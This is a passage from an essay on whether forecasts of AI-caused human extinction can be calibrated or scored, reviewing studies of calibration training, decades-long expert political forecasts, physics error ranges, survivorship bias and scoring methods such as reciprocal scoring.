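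Overconfidence could fall without a detectable change in calibration because the calibration score counts the errors at every level of confidence, and the average error was only a small part of it. Reducing the average error from 17 points to 6, the average for the two groups that got a message, would take about 0.025 off a score that averaged 0.26. An experiment with 96 students could easily miss a change that small. The result for discrimination is more informative because it suggests that the students became less sure of their right answers as well as their wrong ones.

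Kelly and Mandel found the same problem with a commercial course. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after three to four hours of online training, which included repeated practice with feedback. The analysts gave 90% ranges for city populations and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved a lot. On the true-or-false questions they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. The analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely than the rest to improve on the other.

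Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident without making them better at judging how confident to be. They had no untrained comparison group, so something other than the course may have contributed to the change. But if they are right, training like this helps overconfident people but harms others, and nobody knows which group Alice belongs to.

Training can also fail to carry over when only the subject changes. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) asked 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. Participants answered with ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. About half then received a report on their overconfidence, with advice on how to reduce it.

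Before training, this group's ranges contained the right answer 42% of the time. After training, they contained it about 60% of the time on new general-knowledge questions, but only about 50% of the time on questions about petroleum engineering, where the untrained group did just as well. Compared with their own starting point, the trained participants seemed to keep about half of their improvement on the petroleum engineering questions, but small differences between the tests and the groups could easily explain this.

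The researchers suggest that participants didn't realise the lesson also applied to their own field. If so, a reminder might have helped. Such lessons may also fade, since 31 of the 54 participants had already taken a course that taught calibration and did no better than the rest.

The best evidence for training comes from the Good Judgment Project. Between 2011 and 2015 it ran four tournaments of eight to eleven months each, with 100 to 150 questions a year on politics and economics, and randomly assigned people to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour, and its main version taught people to look for comparison classes and base rates, average independent evidence, revise their forecasts in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases. Each year, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than the untrained forecasters'. In *Calibration training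 for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice also report modest gains in forecasts of American college football after less than 30 minutes of training.

The tournament results are hard to reconcile with Bob's view. Both groups could see their scores, so access to feedback doesn't explain why the group given an hour of training did better. People who returned for another year didn't do significantly better than newcomers, although they already had a year of results to learn from.

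Forecasters who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, which the researchers attributed to practice. But someone who updates frequently also has more recent information, and the scoring counted every day that a question was open. So this result doesn't show that practice on one question helps with another.

### Larger errors, but in which direction?

Bob's argument is a reason to expect larger errors about extinction than about rain, but we can't infer from it whether people's probabilities are too high or too low.

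Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* why feedback matters even to someone who reasons perfectly. If she never learns the outcomes, she should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if she thinks they are independent. Tosses of the coin from the urn aren't independent, since they all land the same way. After seeing one toss, she would know how the rest land. Until then, she knows that her 60% will be far off, but she can't improve it by moving it up or down.

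Forecasts about AI may be linked in a similar way. Many of Alice's forecasts may turn out too pessimistic at once if powerful AI is easy to control, and many of Bob's may turn out too optimistic if it is very hard to control.

Real people make mistakes that a perfect reasoner wouldn't, and Kahneman and Klein expect a lack of good feedback to make them too confident. But this applies whichever answer a person favours. People who are almost certain of survival have had no more feedback than Alice, so if Bob uses the argument against her, it also applies to them.

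People who get little feedback aren't always overconfident. Kelly and Mandel say that intelligence analysts rarely get timely or thorough feedback, if they get any. Yet the Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were, if anything, slightly underconfident. They were most underconfident where they were probably under the most pressure to answer for their judgements, so fear of blame may have made them cautious. Their questions were much more ordinary than extinction, which may also have helped them avoid overconfidence. People who forecast extinction may feel different pressures, such as a wish to seem sensible or to get people to act, which could raise or lower their estimates.

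### Habits that need no feedback

Alice might say that she doesn't need feedback on extinction if she has good habits of thought. In an online exchange, someone asked how we know that practice on short-range questions would improve long-range predictions. A supporter of calibration training admitted that we can't be very confident and knew of no study that had tested this, but gave two reasons to expect some benefit.

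One reason was that most people are very overconfident, so training that lowers their confidence should usually help. That is a reasonable assumption about a large group of people, but the intelligence analysts show how it can be wrong.

The other reason was that training may teach people to make honest use of whatever evidence they have. If so, the quality of the evidence should matter more than how far away the event is, and practice on short-range questions people know very little about should help with long-range questions they know equally little about. This is plausible, but it suggests that training should carry over widely, and in the experiments it often didn't. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants improved on some new tasks but not on others, and the petroleum students may have gained nothing in their own field.

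Specific habits have more support. When Koriat and colleagues asked people to write down reasons for and against each answer, they became less overconfident without any feedback. Kahneman and Klein recommend a similar exercise for organisations, which Klein calls a premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has been a disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down why. Alice could imagine that humanity is flourishing in 2100 and explain how that happened, while someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could try to explain the opposite. But the commercial course taught the premortem too, and Kelly and Mandel suspect that it encourages people to lower their confidence even when they don't need to.

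Of the principles taught to forecasters, looking for comparison classes has the best support from the tournaments. In the final year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used, and forecasts that drew on comparison classes were more accurate, though this may be because better forecasters used them more often. For extinction, comparison classes are easy to look for but leave much of the question open, since Freitas-Groff's classes led to very different estimates.

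None of these experiments tested forecasts that took decades to resolve. Researchers could randomly assign people to train on short-range questions or receive no training, then compare the two groups' ten-year forecasts. If the trained group did better, we would have more reason to think that the habits it learned also help with distant events, although the test would still not cover unprecedented events.

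## Expert judgments checked years or decades later

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but researchers have checked the accuracy of experts' old forecasts and measurements, in a few cases after 25 years. The results give some idea of whether people's errors about the distant future resemble their errors about next year.

### Forecasts over months and years

Much of the evidence that experts are overconfident about politics comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected their forecasts in the 1980s and 1990s and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions offered three possible futures, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Experts struggled to do better on their own subjects than people from other fields did.

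Luke Muehlhauser gives Tetlock's scores in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The table converts them into more familiar units.

| Forecasts | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1 to 2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3 to 5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
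| Non-experts, 1 to 2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3 to 5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

Calibration was poor but hardly changed as people forecast further ahead. Discrimination got worse, and the experts lost the small advantage they had in forecasts 1 to 2 years ahead.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock later helped to run, had much better results. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions from the project's first three years. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were more overconfident when they claimed to be certain, as those forecasts came true only 84% of the time.

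The two projects measured miscalibration differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a correction based on Tetlock's first experts would probably have been much too large for the later volunteers, even though both groups forecast world politics. Moore and colleagues point out that the earlier experts had no incentives for accuracy, no practice and no timely feedback, and that some volunteers also had training.

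The volunteers' questions were also very different from a question about extinction. They stayed open for 114 days on average, and the tournament's sponsor left out events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. It would have excluded an event that everyone put at 0.5%, which is the probability one of the Bobs gives to extinction. A year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were hardly better than chance at telling which outcome was more likely. Superforecasters were much better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

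Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, take the project's results as evidence that people can forecast unique events, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. They add that individuals are often overconfident, but the average of many forecasts can be too cautious because each person may know only part of what the group knows. The project's researchers therefore sometimes moved averages closer to 0% or 100%. If this also applies to extinction, it might be right to make one person's estimate less extreme but wrong to do the same to a survey's average.

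### Old forecasts that nobody can score

Researchers could test longer-term forecasts by looking up what people predicted decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this and found that he could learn very little from it.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others that year expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

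Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The two sources researchers found for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

The biggest obstacle to measuring calibration is that forecasters rarely said how sure they were, so researchers have no probabilities to compare with the outcomes.

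Open Philanthropy paid for a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, but Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it. The researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1975, one forecaster correctly predicted which antennas a network of space-communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked this forecast wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

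Some forecasts of AI-caused extinction avoid these problems, because everyone's death is a fairly precise outcome and people often attach a probability and a date to it. But we can't learn how well calibrated these forecasts are from older ones that had neither a probability nor a date.

### Twenty-five years later

Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts that would take much longer to check. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored these forecasts over periods of up to 25 years.

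Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted anyone who had worked or written on a subject as an expert on it, which gave them 15 experts on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders.

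India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Across both groups' questions, 5 of the 42 possible declarations (12%) happened within 25 years, and 9 of the 40 borders (23%) changed. The table shows the Brier scores, including those of a forecaster who always said 0%.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
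| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: always 0% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Borders: always 0% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Forecasts on both subjects were less accurate the further ahead they went, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on the other subject. Part of this decline has nothing to do with skill. Few countries change in five years, so forecasters can easily score well by predicting no change, but this gets harder over longer periods. Both groups were still doing well after 25 years compared with always saying 0%.

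Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for everyone else. The border experts gave 37% and 14%, slightly worse than the others' 41% and 14%. So expertise might help us decide whose long-range forecasts to trust on one subject but not on another, even within international politics.

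The penalty for miscalibration was only 0.002 or 0.003 for every group, lower than the tornado forecasters' 0.004. This is surprisingly good, although it must have helped that people could safely say 0% about countries such as Sweden.

### Too high on one subject, too low on the other

Over 25 years, forecasters gave nuclear declarations an average chance of about 17%, which was 6 percentage points too high. They gave border changes about 20%, which was 3 points too low. Over all three periods, their probabilities averaged about 2 points too high for nuclear weapons and 2 points too low for borders.

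The 34 people from 1997 answered both sets of questions on the same scale, so differences between people can't explain much of this. Using their errors on nuclear weapons to correct their forecasts about borders would have increased the average error. This is direct evidence against assuming that the direction of error carries over from one subject to another, and these two sets of questions are much more like each other than either is like questions about extinction.

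But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both results depended on very few events. Tetlock and his coauthors, and the colleagues they consulted, thought Iran was the only country whose outcome could plausibly have been different. If Iran had tested a weapon by 2013, 7 of the 42 declarations (17%) would have happened, and the overestimate would have almost vanished. The researchers also say people could dispute whether the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea changed. If it didn't, the figure for borders falls to 20%, and that error almost vanishes too.

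The answer scale may also have affected the results. Forecasters could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. If the true beliefs behind those zeros averaged 3%, rounding them down made the average forecast about 2 points too low, which is as large as the entire underestimate on borders. Rounding beliefs between 5% and 10% up to 10% would have moved the average the other way. The scale also makes the study useless for judging very small probabilities, because someone who thought an event had a 4% chance would give the same answer as someone who thought it was impossible.

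The nuclear experts overestimated the danger less than the others did, by about 1 point across all periods compared with about 3. Tetlock and colleagues had instead expected the experts to exaggerate it, since people who study a threat benefit when others take it seriously. Critics of extinction forecasts make a similar argument about AI safety researchers. The nuclear result suggests that we shouldn't assume this argument is right, but a result from 15 experts on another subject is too little evidence to reject it.

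The researchers also chose subjects where between 5% and 25% of cases would change over the period, to give forecasters a fair chance. They picked countries where they could imagine a change and left out ones like Iceland and Fiji, but no one can select cases this way for extinction.

### How risk adds up over time

Even someone who judges next year's risk perfectly can go wrong when she extends it to a century. If the chance of an event is f each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

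1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues use nuclear war as their example. A risk of 1% a year compounds to 63.4% over a century. A person who adds the yearly risks gets 100%, and one who averages them gets 1%.

Their forecasters didn't fully make either mistake. On average, their 10-year probabilities were 4 points higher than their 5-year ones, and their 25-year probabilities were another 8 points higher. But most of those who started at 10% or more didn't raise their estimates as much as the formula requires. The nuclear experts came closest to following it.

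In 1997 the researchers also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares the average answers with the probabilities we get by applying the formula to each group's 10-year figure.

| Period | Nuclear experts | Formula | Others | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
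| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' averages follow the formula quite closely, while the others' averages fall far below it. The others' error looks larger in the table than it was, because they disagreed widely, and applying the formula to each person before averaging would give lower figures. Even so, the others probably paid too little attention to the length of the period.

If people do the same with extinction, their probabilities for this decade and for this century will be too close together, but that doesn't tell us which one is wrong. Someone who says 5% for both may have thought carefully about the decade and forgotten to add the later risk, so her figure for the century is too low. Or she may have thought about the century and forgotten to subtract the later risk, so her figure for the decade is too high. The two errors can also cancel. Most forecasters in the study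 raised their estimates too slowly, but their 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons were still too high.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk is also a good reason to depart from the formula. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. Her estimate for next year is 1%, but her estimate for the century should be about 43%, not 63%, because there is an even chance that there is no risk. Another good reason is that the risk may be concentrated in a short period. If Alice thinks that everything depends on whether people can control the first very powerful AI systems, most of her risk belongs to the years around their arrival, so her probability should rise steeply and then level off. To find out whether she is ignoring the length of the period, we would have to ask her about several periods and about her reasons.

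### Error ranges in physics

Political forecasters might be miscalibrated because their subject is unpredictable, or because they answer quickly. Physicists who measure the speed of light or the mass of a particle work much more carefully and report how uncertain they are. Later measurements are usually more precise, so others can use them to check whether the stated uncertainty was large enough.

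Henrion and Fischhoff (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a reprint of work from 1986, checked the stated uncertainty in a long series of measurements. Only 2% of true values should fall outside a 98% confidence range, but 7% did for 306 estimates of particle properties. For seven other sets of estimates, the figure ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

*Not Normal* (Bailey 2016), a much larger check, had similar results. It compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, using 41,000 measurements from physics, medicine and other fields. If errors followed a normal distribution, two measurements would differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty about 5% of the time, and by more than five times almost never.

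| Measurements | Differ by more than the combined uncertainty | By more than twice | By more than five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 47% | 18% | 2.0% |

For physical constants, small disagreements were only somewhat more common than they should have been, but very large ones were more than 100,000 times as common. This may not be entirely the physicists' fault, because they usually report one figure for their uncertainty, and other people assume a bell curve to calculate how unlikely a large error is. A physicist who never assumed a bell curve didn't claim that a large error was nearly impossible.

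Some large errors come from causes that nobody has thought of. For years, physicists measuring a particle's mass at the LEP collider didn't know that passing trains affected their results. Electric current leaked from the railway lines and flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe, which changed its magnetic field. The same failure to think of ways to be wrong may explain overconfidence in quizzes, so it seems that even very careful experts are prone to it.

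That is some evidence that overprecision extends to forecasts about AI. If it does, someone whose argument implies a one in a million or a 99.9% chance of extinction should ask how likely the argument is to be wrong. Someone who estimates 20% or 50% has much less reason to change their estimate.

*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) suggests widening today's error ranges by an amount worked out from past errors in relevant data. Shlyakhter's own results show why it is difficult to transfer the size of a correction from one kind of data to another. On the curves he fitted, about 10% of physical measurements missed by more than three times their stated uncertainty, compared with about a third of projections of national populations and American energy use. A correction from physics would have been far too small for the projections. The projections also came with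 high and low estimates but no stated probability, so Shlyakhter had to assume what probability each range was meant to cover.

Looking further ahead didn't necessarily make overprecision worse. American energy projections for 1990 had smaller errors when made in 1987 than in 1983. But the 1987 forecasters also gave narrower ranges, so the errors were about as large relative to the stated uncertainty.

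Laboratories that were well calibrated on one kind of measurement weren't always well calibrated on another. Bailey looked separately at the six national laboratories that had reported the most measurements of physical standards, such as mass and length. Extreme disagreements were much rarer among those measurements. But when the same laboratories did chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, extreme disagreements were about as common as in chemical analysis generally.

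### From borders to extinction

These studies extend the tested range for political forecasts from about 5 years to 25. They show that some people can still tell likely events from unlikely ones that far ahead, on at least some subjects. The 2022 tournament on existential risk has also produced results on AI progress, but only over three years.

Extinction differs from the tested events in its distance in time and in its lack of precedent. Countries had built nuclear weapons and moved borders before, so forecasters in 1997 knew what usually led up to such changes. The question about nuclear war is the closest these studies come to a forecast of extinction. People had used nuclear weapons in 1945, but not in the half-century before the forecasts.

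The experts have the better record on that question so far, because they gave nuclear war a lower probability and it hasn't happened. But 25 years without nuclear war provide only weak feedback, as years of survival do for forecasts of extinction. Those 25 years raise the odds in favour of the experts' 11% over the others' 18% by only about 9%. If someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the experts would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues warn that top forecasters will score worse than other people whenever a disaster happens that they had considered less likely than others did.

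Even if the experts are better judges of nuclear war, their record doesn't help much with the longer forecasts, because the two groups nearly agree about the next 50 and 100 years. Views of nuclear deterrence divided people more. Those who thought deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of war, and the link was strongest for the 100-year forecasts, with a correlation of 0.77. A person's long-range probability seems to depend heavily on a theory that short-range questions barely test. The same may be true of Alice, whose probability depends on whether she thinks people can control an AI more capable than they are.

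## How to score a forecast of extinction

Nobody could grade forecasts after human extinction, so researchers have looked for ways to grade them without the outcome. Rarity may cause a separate problem, because even a complete record can provide little evidence of how someone judges very unlikely events.

### What survivors can see

Suppose 100 independent worlds each face a true 10% risk of extinction this century, and a forecaster in each world correctly says 10%. About ten worlds end and about 90 survive. Each surviving forecaster sees only that extinction did not happen. If the survivors pooled their results, they would find about 90 forecasts of 10% and no extinctions, and they might conclude that people who say 10% are far too pessimistic.

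Suppose 100 worlds each faced a 60% risk of extinction, and everyone in them had forecast 60%. About 40 worlds would survive, and the people in them would conclude that the forecast was too high. They would conclude the same about any forecast above zero, because only survivors would be left to keep the calibration record.

The Brier scores of two kinds of forecaster show what goes wrong.

| Forecast in every world | Average score in all 100 worlds | Average score in the 90 surviving worlds |
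|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects her best score if she reports her true credence. This holds only if she receives the score whatever happens. If an organiser can pay her only when humanity survives, her best strategy is to forecast a 0% chance of extinction whatever she believes, because that forecast gets the best score in every case where she can be paid.

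Betting has the same problem, though Alice could get around it by taking the money first. If she thinks extinction has a 10% chance, she should accept $100 now in return for repaying up to about $111 if humanity survives. But if the repayment is 30 years away, the extra $11 amounts to less than 0.4% interest a year, so her answer would depend much more on interest rates than on AI. The bet would also only show the probability she assigns to extinction, without measuring how accurate it is.

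Survivorship can distort estimates of natural risks too. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people will underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented people from existing, because everyone who studies the Earth's past lives on a planet where no such catastrophe happened. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had avoided this bias in 2005 by using the date when the Earth formed. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

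The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record is biased in this way. Either way, survival can still be weak evidence of safety. If we add another 100 worlds with no risk, 100 safe worlds and about 90 dangerous ones will survive. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of world she lives in should think a safe one slightly more likely. But she shouldn't count the 90 pooled forecasts as 90 separate failures, because the worlds where the forecast came true are missing from the record.

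For the same reason, anyone who can look up past predictions of human extinction will find that none came true, even if some were reasonable.

### How many questions it takes to expose a bias

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if someone recorded every outcome, scores couldn't show whether a forecaster overestimates rare dangers. They consider the Brier score and the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the best possible score is 0. She gets about −0.1 if she gave 90% to what happened, −4.6 if she gave it 1%, and minus infinity if she gave it 0%.

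Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in which forecasters F and G both know the true chance of every event, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true chance. G does the same, but never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster, yet they calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

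The numbers of questions needed are so large because G's floor, ε = 0.01, affects only 1% of the questions and worsens G's score only slightly on those. F's average advantage is therefore proportional to ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier score, while luck makes both forecasters' scores vary by far more than that. As ε shrinks, the number of questions needed grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score.

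But Narayanan and Kapoor give F and G different sets of questions, so one of them may score better just by getting easier ones. If both answer the same questions, they give identical answers whenever the true chance is above 1%, and all the luck on those questions cancels out. For a true chance p, the calculation under the logarithmic rule becomes:

F's average advantage = ∫ from 0 to ε of [p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))] dp ≈ ε²/4

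variance of the difference ≈ ∫ from 0 to ε of p [ln(p/ε)]² dp = ε²/4

questions needed ≈ 1.645² × variance / advantage² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and corresponds to a 95% chance that F gets the better score. The next table compares the results with Narayanan and Kapoor's, and adds the Brier score and a set of questions only about rare events.

| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all with true chances below 1% |
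|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 100 million | About 108,000 | About 1,100 |
| Brier | About 1 trillion | About 81,000 | About 810 |

The normal distribution is only a rough guide here, because just five or six of the 1,100 rare events would happen. A more exact calculation raises the figures in the last two columns by 20% to 30%.

A thousand questions is a lot, but feasible. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, and language-model software can now write well over a thousand usable questions in one run.

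Larger errors are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare someone who puts extinction at 1% with someone who puts it at one in a million. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and was right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. So if none did, we would have good reason to think she was overestimating. The same test of a 1 in 10,000 forecast would take about 30,000 events.

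Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of bias undetectable. The greater difficulty is that nobody has 300 events comparable to extinction by AI. An organiser could ask about dam failures and plane crashes instead, but that again raises the question of whether they belong in the same reference class as extinction by AI.

### Very small probabilities

The choice of scoring rule affects how carefully people think about small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0%. Her expected Brier score is only 0.0001 worse than if she had said 1%, so she has almost no reason to take more care. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic rule for this reason. Under that rule, a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty, so later forecasts can never repair her average score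 as they can under the Brier rule.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that several forecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risk gave extinction a probability of exactly zero, and suggests they meant that it was astronomically low. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic rule would discourage such answers because it gives an infinite penalty if the event happens, but nobody could apply that penalty after an extinction.

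Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster who is unsure of a risk does best by reporting the average of her range, weighted by how plausible she finds each value. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote, but they worry that the logarithmic rule encourages people to exaggerate, because such a forecaster would be wise to report the top of her range. Suppose she is 90% sure that the chance of some disaster is one in a million, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average is about 1%. That is 10,000 times the figure she finds most plausible, but it is still her correct credence that the disaster will happen.

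A single probability doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is. In 2025, researchers proposed a way to score people who give a set of probabilities instead of one. The decision-maker first tells the forecaster how he will use the set to make a decision, for example by taking the average or the worst case. The scoring rule also has a random element, which removes the incentive to misreport. This method could suit someone who thinks the risk of extinction is between 0.01% and 5%, but the organiser would still need an outcome to score the forecast against.

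People's answers also depend heavily on the format of the question. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a survey in which members of the public gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. Their estimates were about a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. A commenter who works for the institute expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this. In experiments on other unlikely hazards, showing people a list of comparison risks didn't reduce the effect of the format.

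We can't use scores to determine which format is better. If extinction doesn't happen, a person who said 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004, and a person who said one in 30 million gets almost exactly 0. The institute lists better ways to ask for low probabilities as a research topic in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser score a forecast about the year 2100 right away, because the score doesn't depend on the outcome. As Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Reciprocal Scoring*, the organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

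People might guess the consensus without doing research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could win by all saying zero, by all saying 100 million after a quick search, or by all saying 500 million after serious work. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, the other two can win only by doing it too.

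The argument depends on people who do the research expecting one another to reach the same answer. In their mathematical model, Karger and colleagues also assume that each person's research is as likely to produce an estimate that is too high as one that is too low. The errors then cancel out across the group, so the best way to predict the median is to look for the truth. If everyone's research errs in the same direction, the method rewards forecasters for sharing the error.

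Suppose Alice puts the probability of extinction at 10% but expects the other group's median to be 0.4%. If she cares only about the prize, she should answer 0.4%. The model also covers people who want to be right for its own sake. If Alice cares about that and the prize equally, she should answer 5.2%, the midpoint. A larger prize is meant to make her work harder, but it would also move her answer closer to 0.4%.

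Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has no reason to expect bias from people known to be accurate. But those people earned their reputation for accuracy on short-range questions. If their skill doesn't carry over to extinction, their median may be biased, and Alice would lose money by saying so.

Two studies tested the method. In one, 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021 forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new Covid cases in India. The researchers told one group that its forecasts would be scored against the outcomes, a second that its forecasts would be scored against those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that its forecasts would not be scored. On a scale where lower is better, the groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively.

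People scored on predicting the superforecasters did about as well as people scored on predicting the outcomes, judging by their middle estimates. A second measure, which used the whole range each person gave, slightly favoured the group scored on outcomes. But these forecasts looked less than four weeks ahead, and the researchers gave participants a link to past data for every question. Someone who expects a panel to consult the same data can use it to predict the panel's answer, but forecasters of extinction have no such data.

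The second study took place in the summer of 2020. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of American Covid deaths, and estimated how many lives 13 policies or combinations of policies would save that year. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled forecasts of total deaths were much less successful.

| Period | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
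|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 280,000 | Almost 379,000 |
| 2021 | About 110,000 | Almost 317,000 by the end of September |

The policy ranking may still have been good, but the teams got the level of deaths badly wrong, and Alice and Bob disagree about the level of a risk.

In a survey after the second study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though the difference was usually small.

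Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method can work for AI-caused extinction, because there is so little evidence to find that more effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth. They add that once a tournament publishes its medians, later forecasters can start from those numbers and adjust them slightly. These forecasters' answers would then converge even if nobody had learned anything. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams can come from shared misconceptions.

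They still expect reciprocal scoring to help with distant events, because people may think more carefully when they know they will get a score within days. They plan to ask each long-range question twice, once about the event and once about the other team's forecast, and see which kind of answer stays accurate for longer. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, and its organisers are checking whether people who predict others' forecasts well also make better long-range forecasts. That would test the method on ordinary events decades away, but not on extinction.

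### Early indicators

Another approach is to score forecasters on nearer events linked to the distant one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest choosing short-range questions that are each strongly linked to the long-range outcome but only weakly linked to one another. In their example, experts in 2015 nominated three early signs of AI causing major upheaval in white-collar jobs by about 2040.

Scoring forecasts of early signs helps us judge forecasts of extinction only if the signs are connected to extinction and people who forecast the signs well also forecast extinction well. Karger and his co-authors say that nobody knows how quickly these links weaken with time. They also have no objective way to check whether the experts chose good signs.

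An indicator can help settle a dispute only if the two sides give it different probabilities. Suppose Alice's view implies a 30% chance that AI will cause a disaster with thousands of deaths by 2030, and Bob's implies 10%. If the disaster happens, the odds in favour of Alice's view should triple. If it doesn't, they should fall by about a fifth. But if both views implied 30%, neither result would be evidence of who is right about extinction.

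*What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that, when more of the tournament's questions resolve, the institute plans to check whether people who are accurate five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks from everyone else. If they do, anyone who believes that the better forecasters on those questions are also better on extinction should move towards their views, though doubters will say that extinction is still a different kind of question.

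### Conditional trees

Conditional trees make the link between near and distant events explicit. A forecaster says how likely some near-term event is, and then how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't. Suppose Alice gives a major AI disaster a 20% chance, and puts extinction at 15% if the disaster happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her overall credence in extinction should then be:

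0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%

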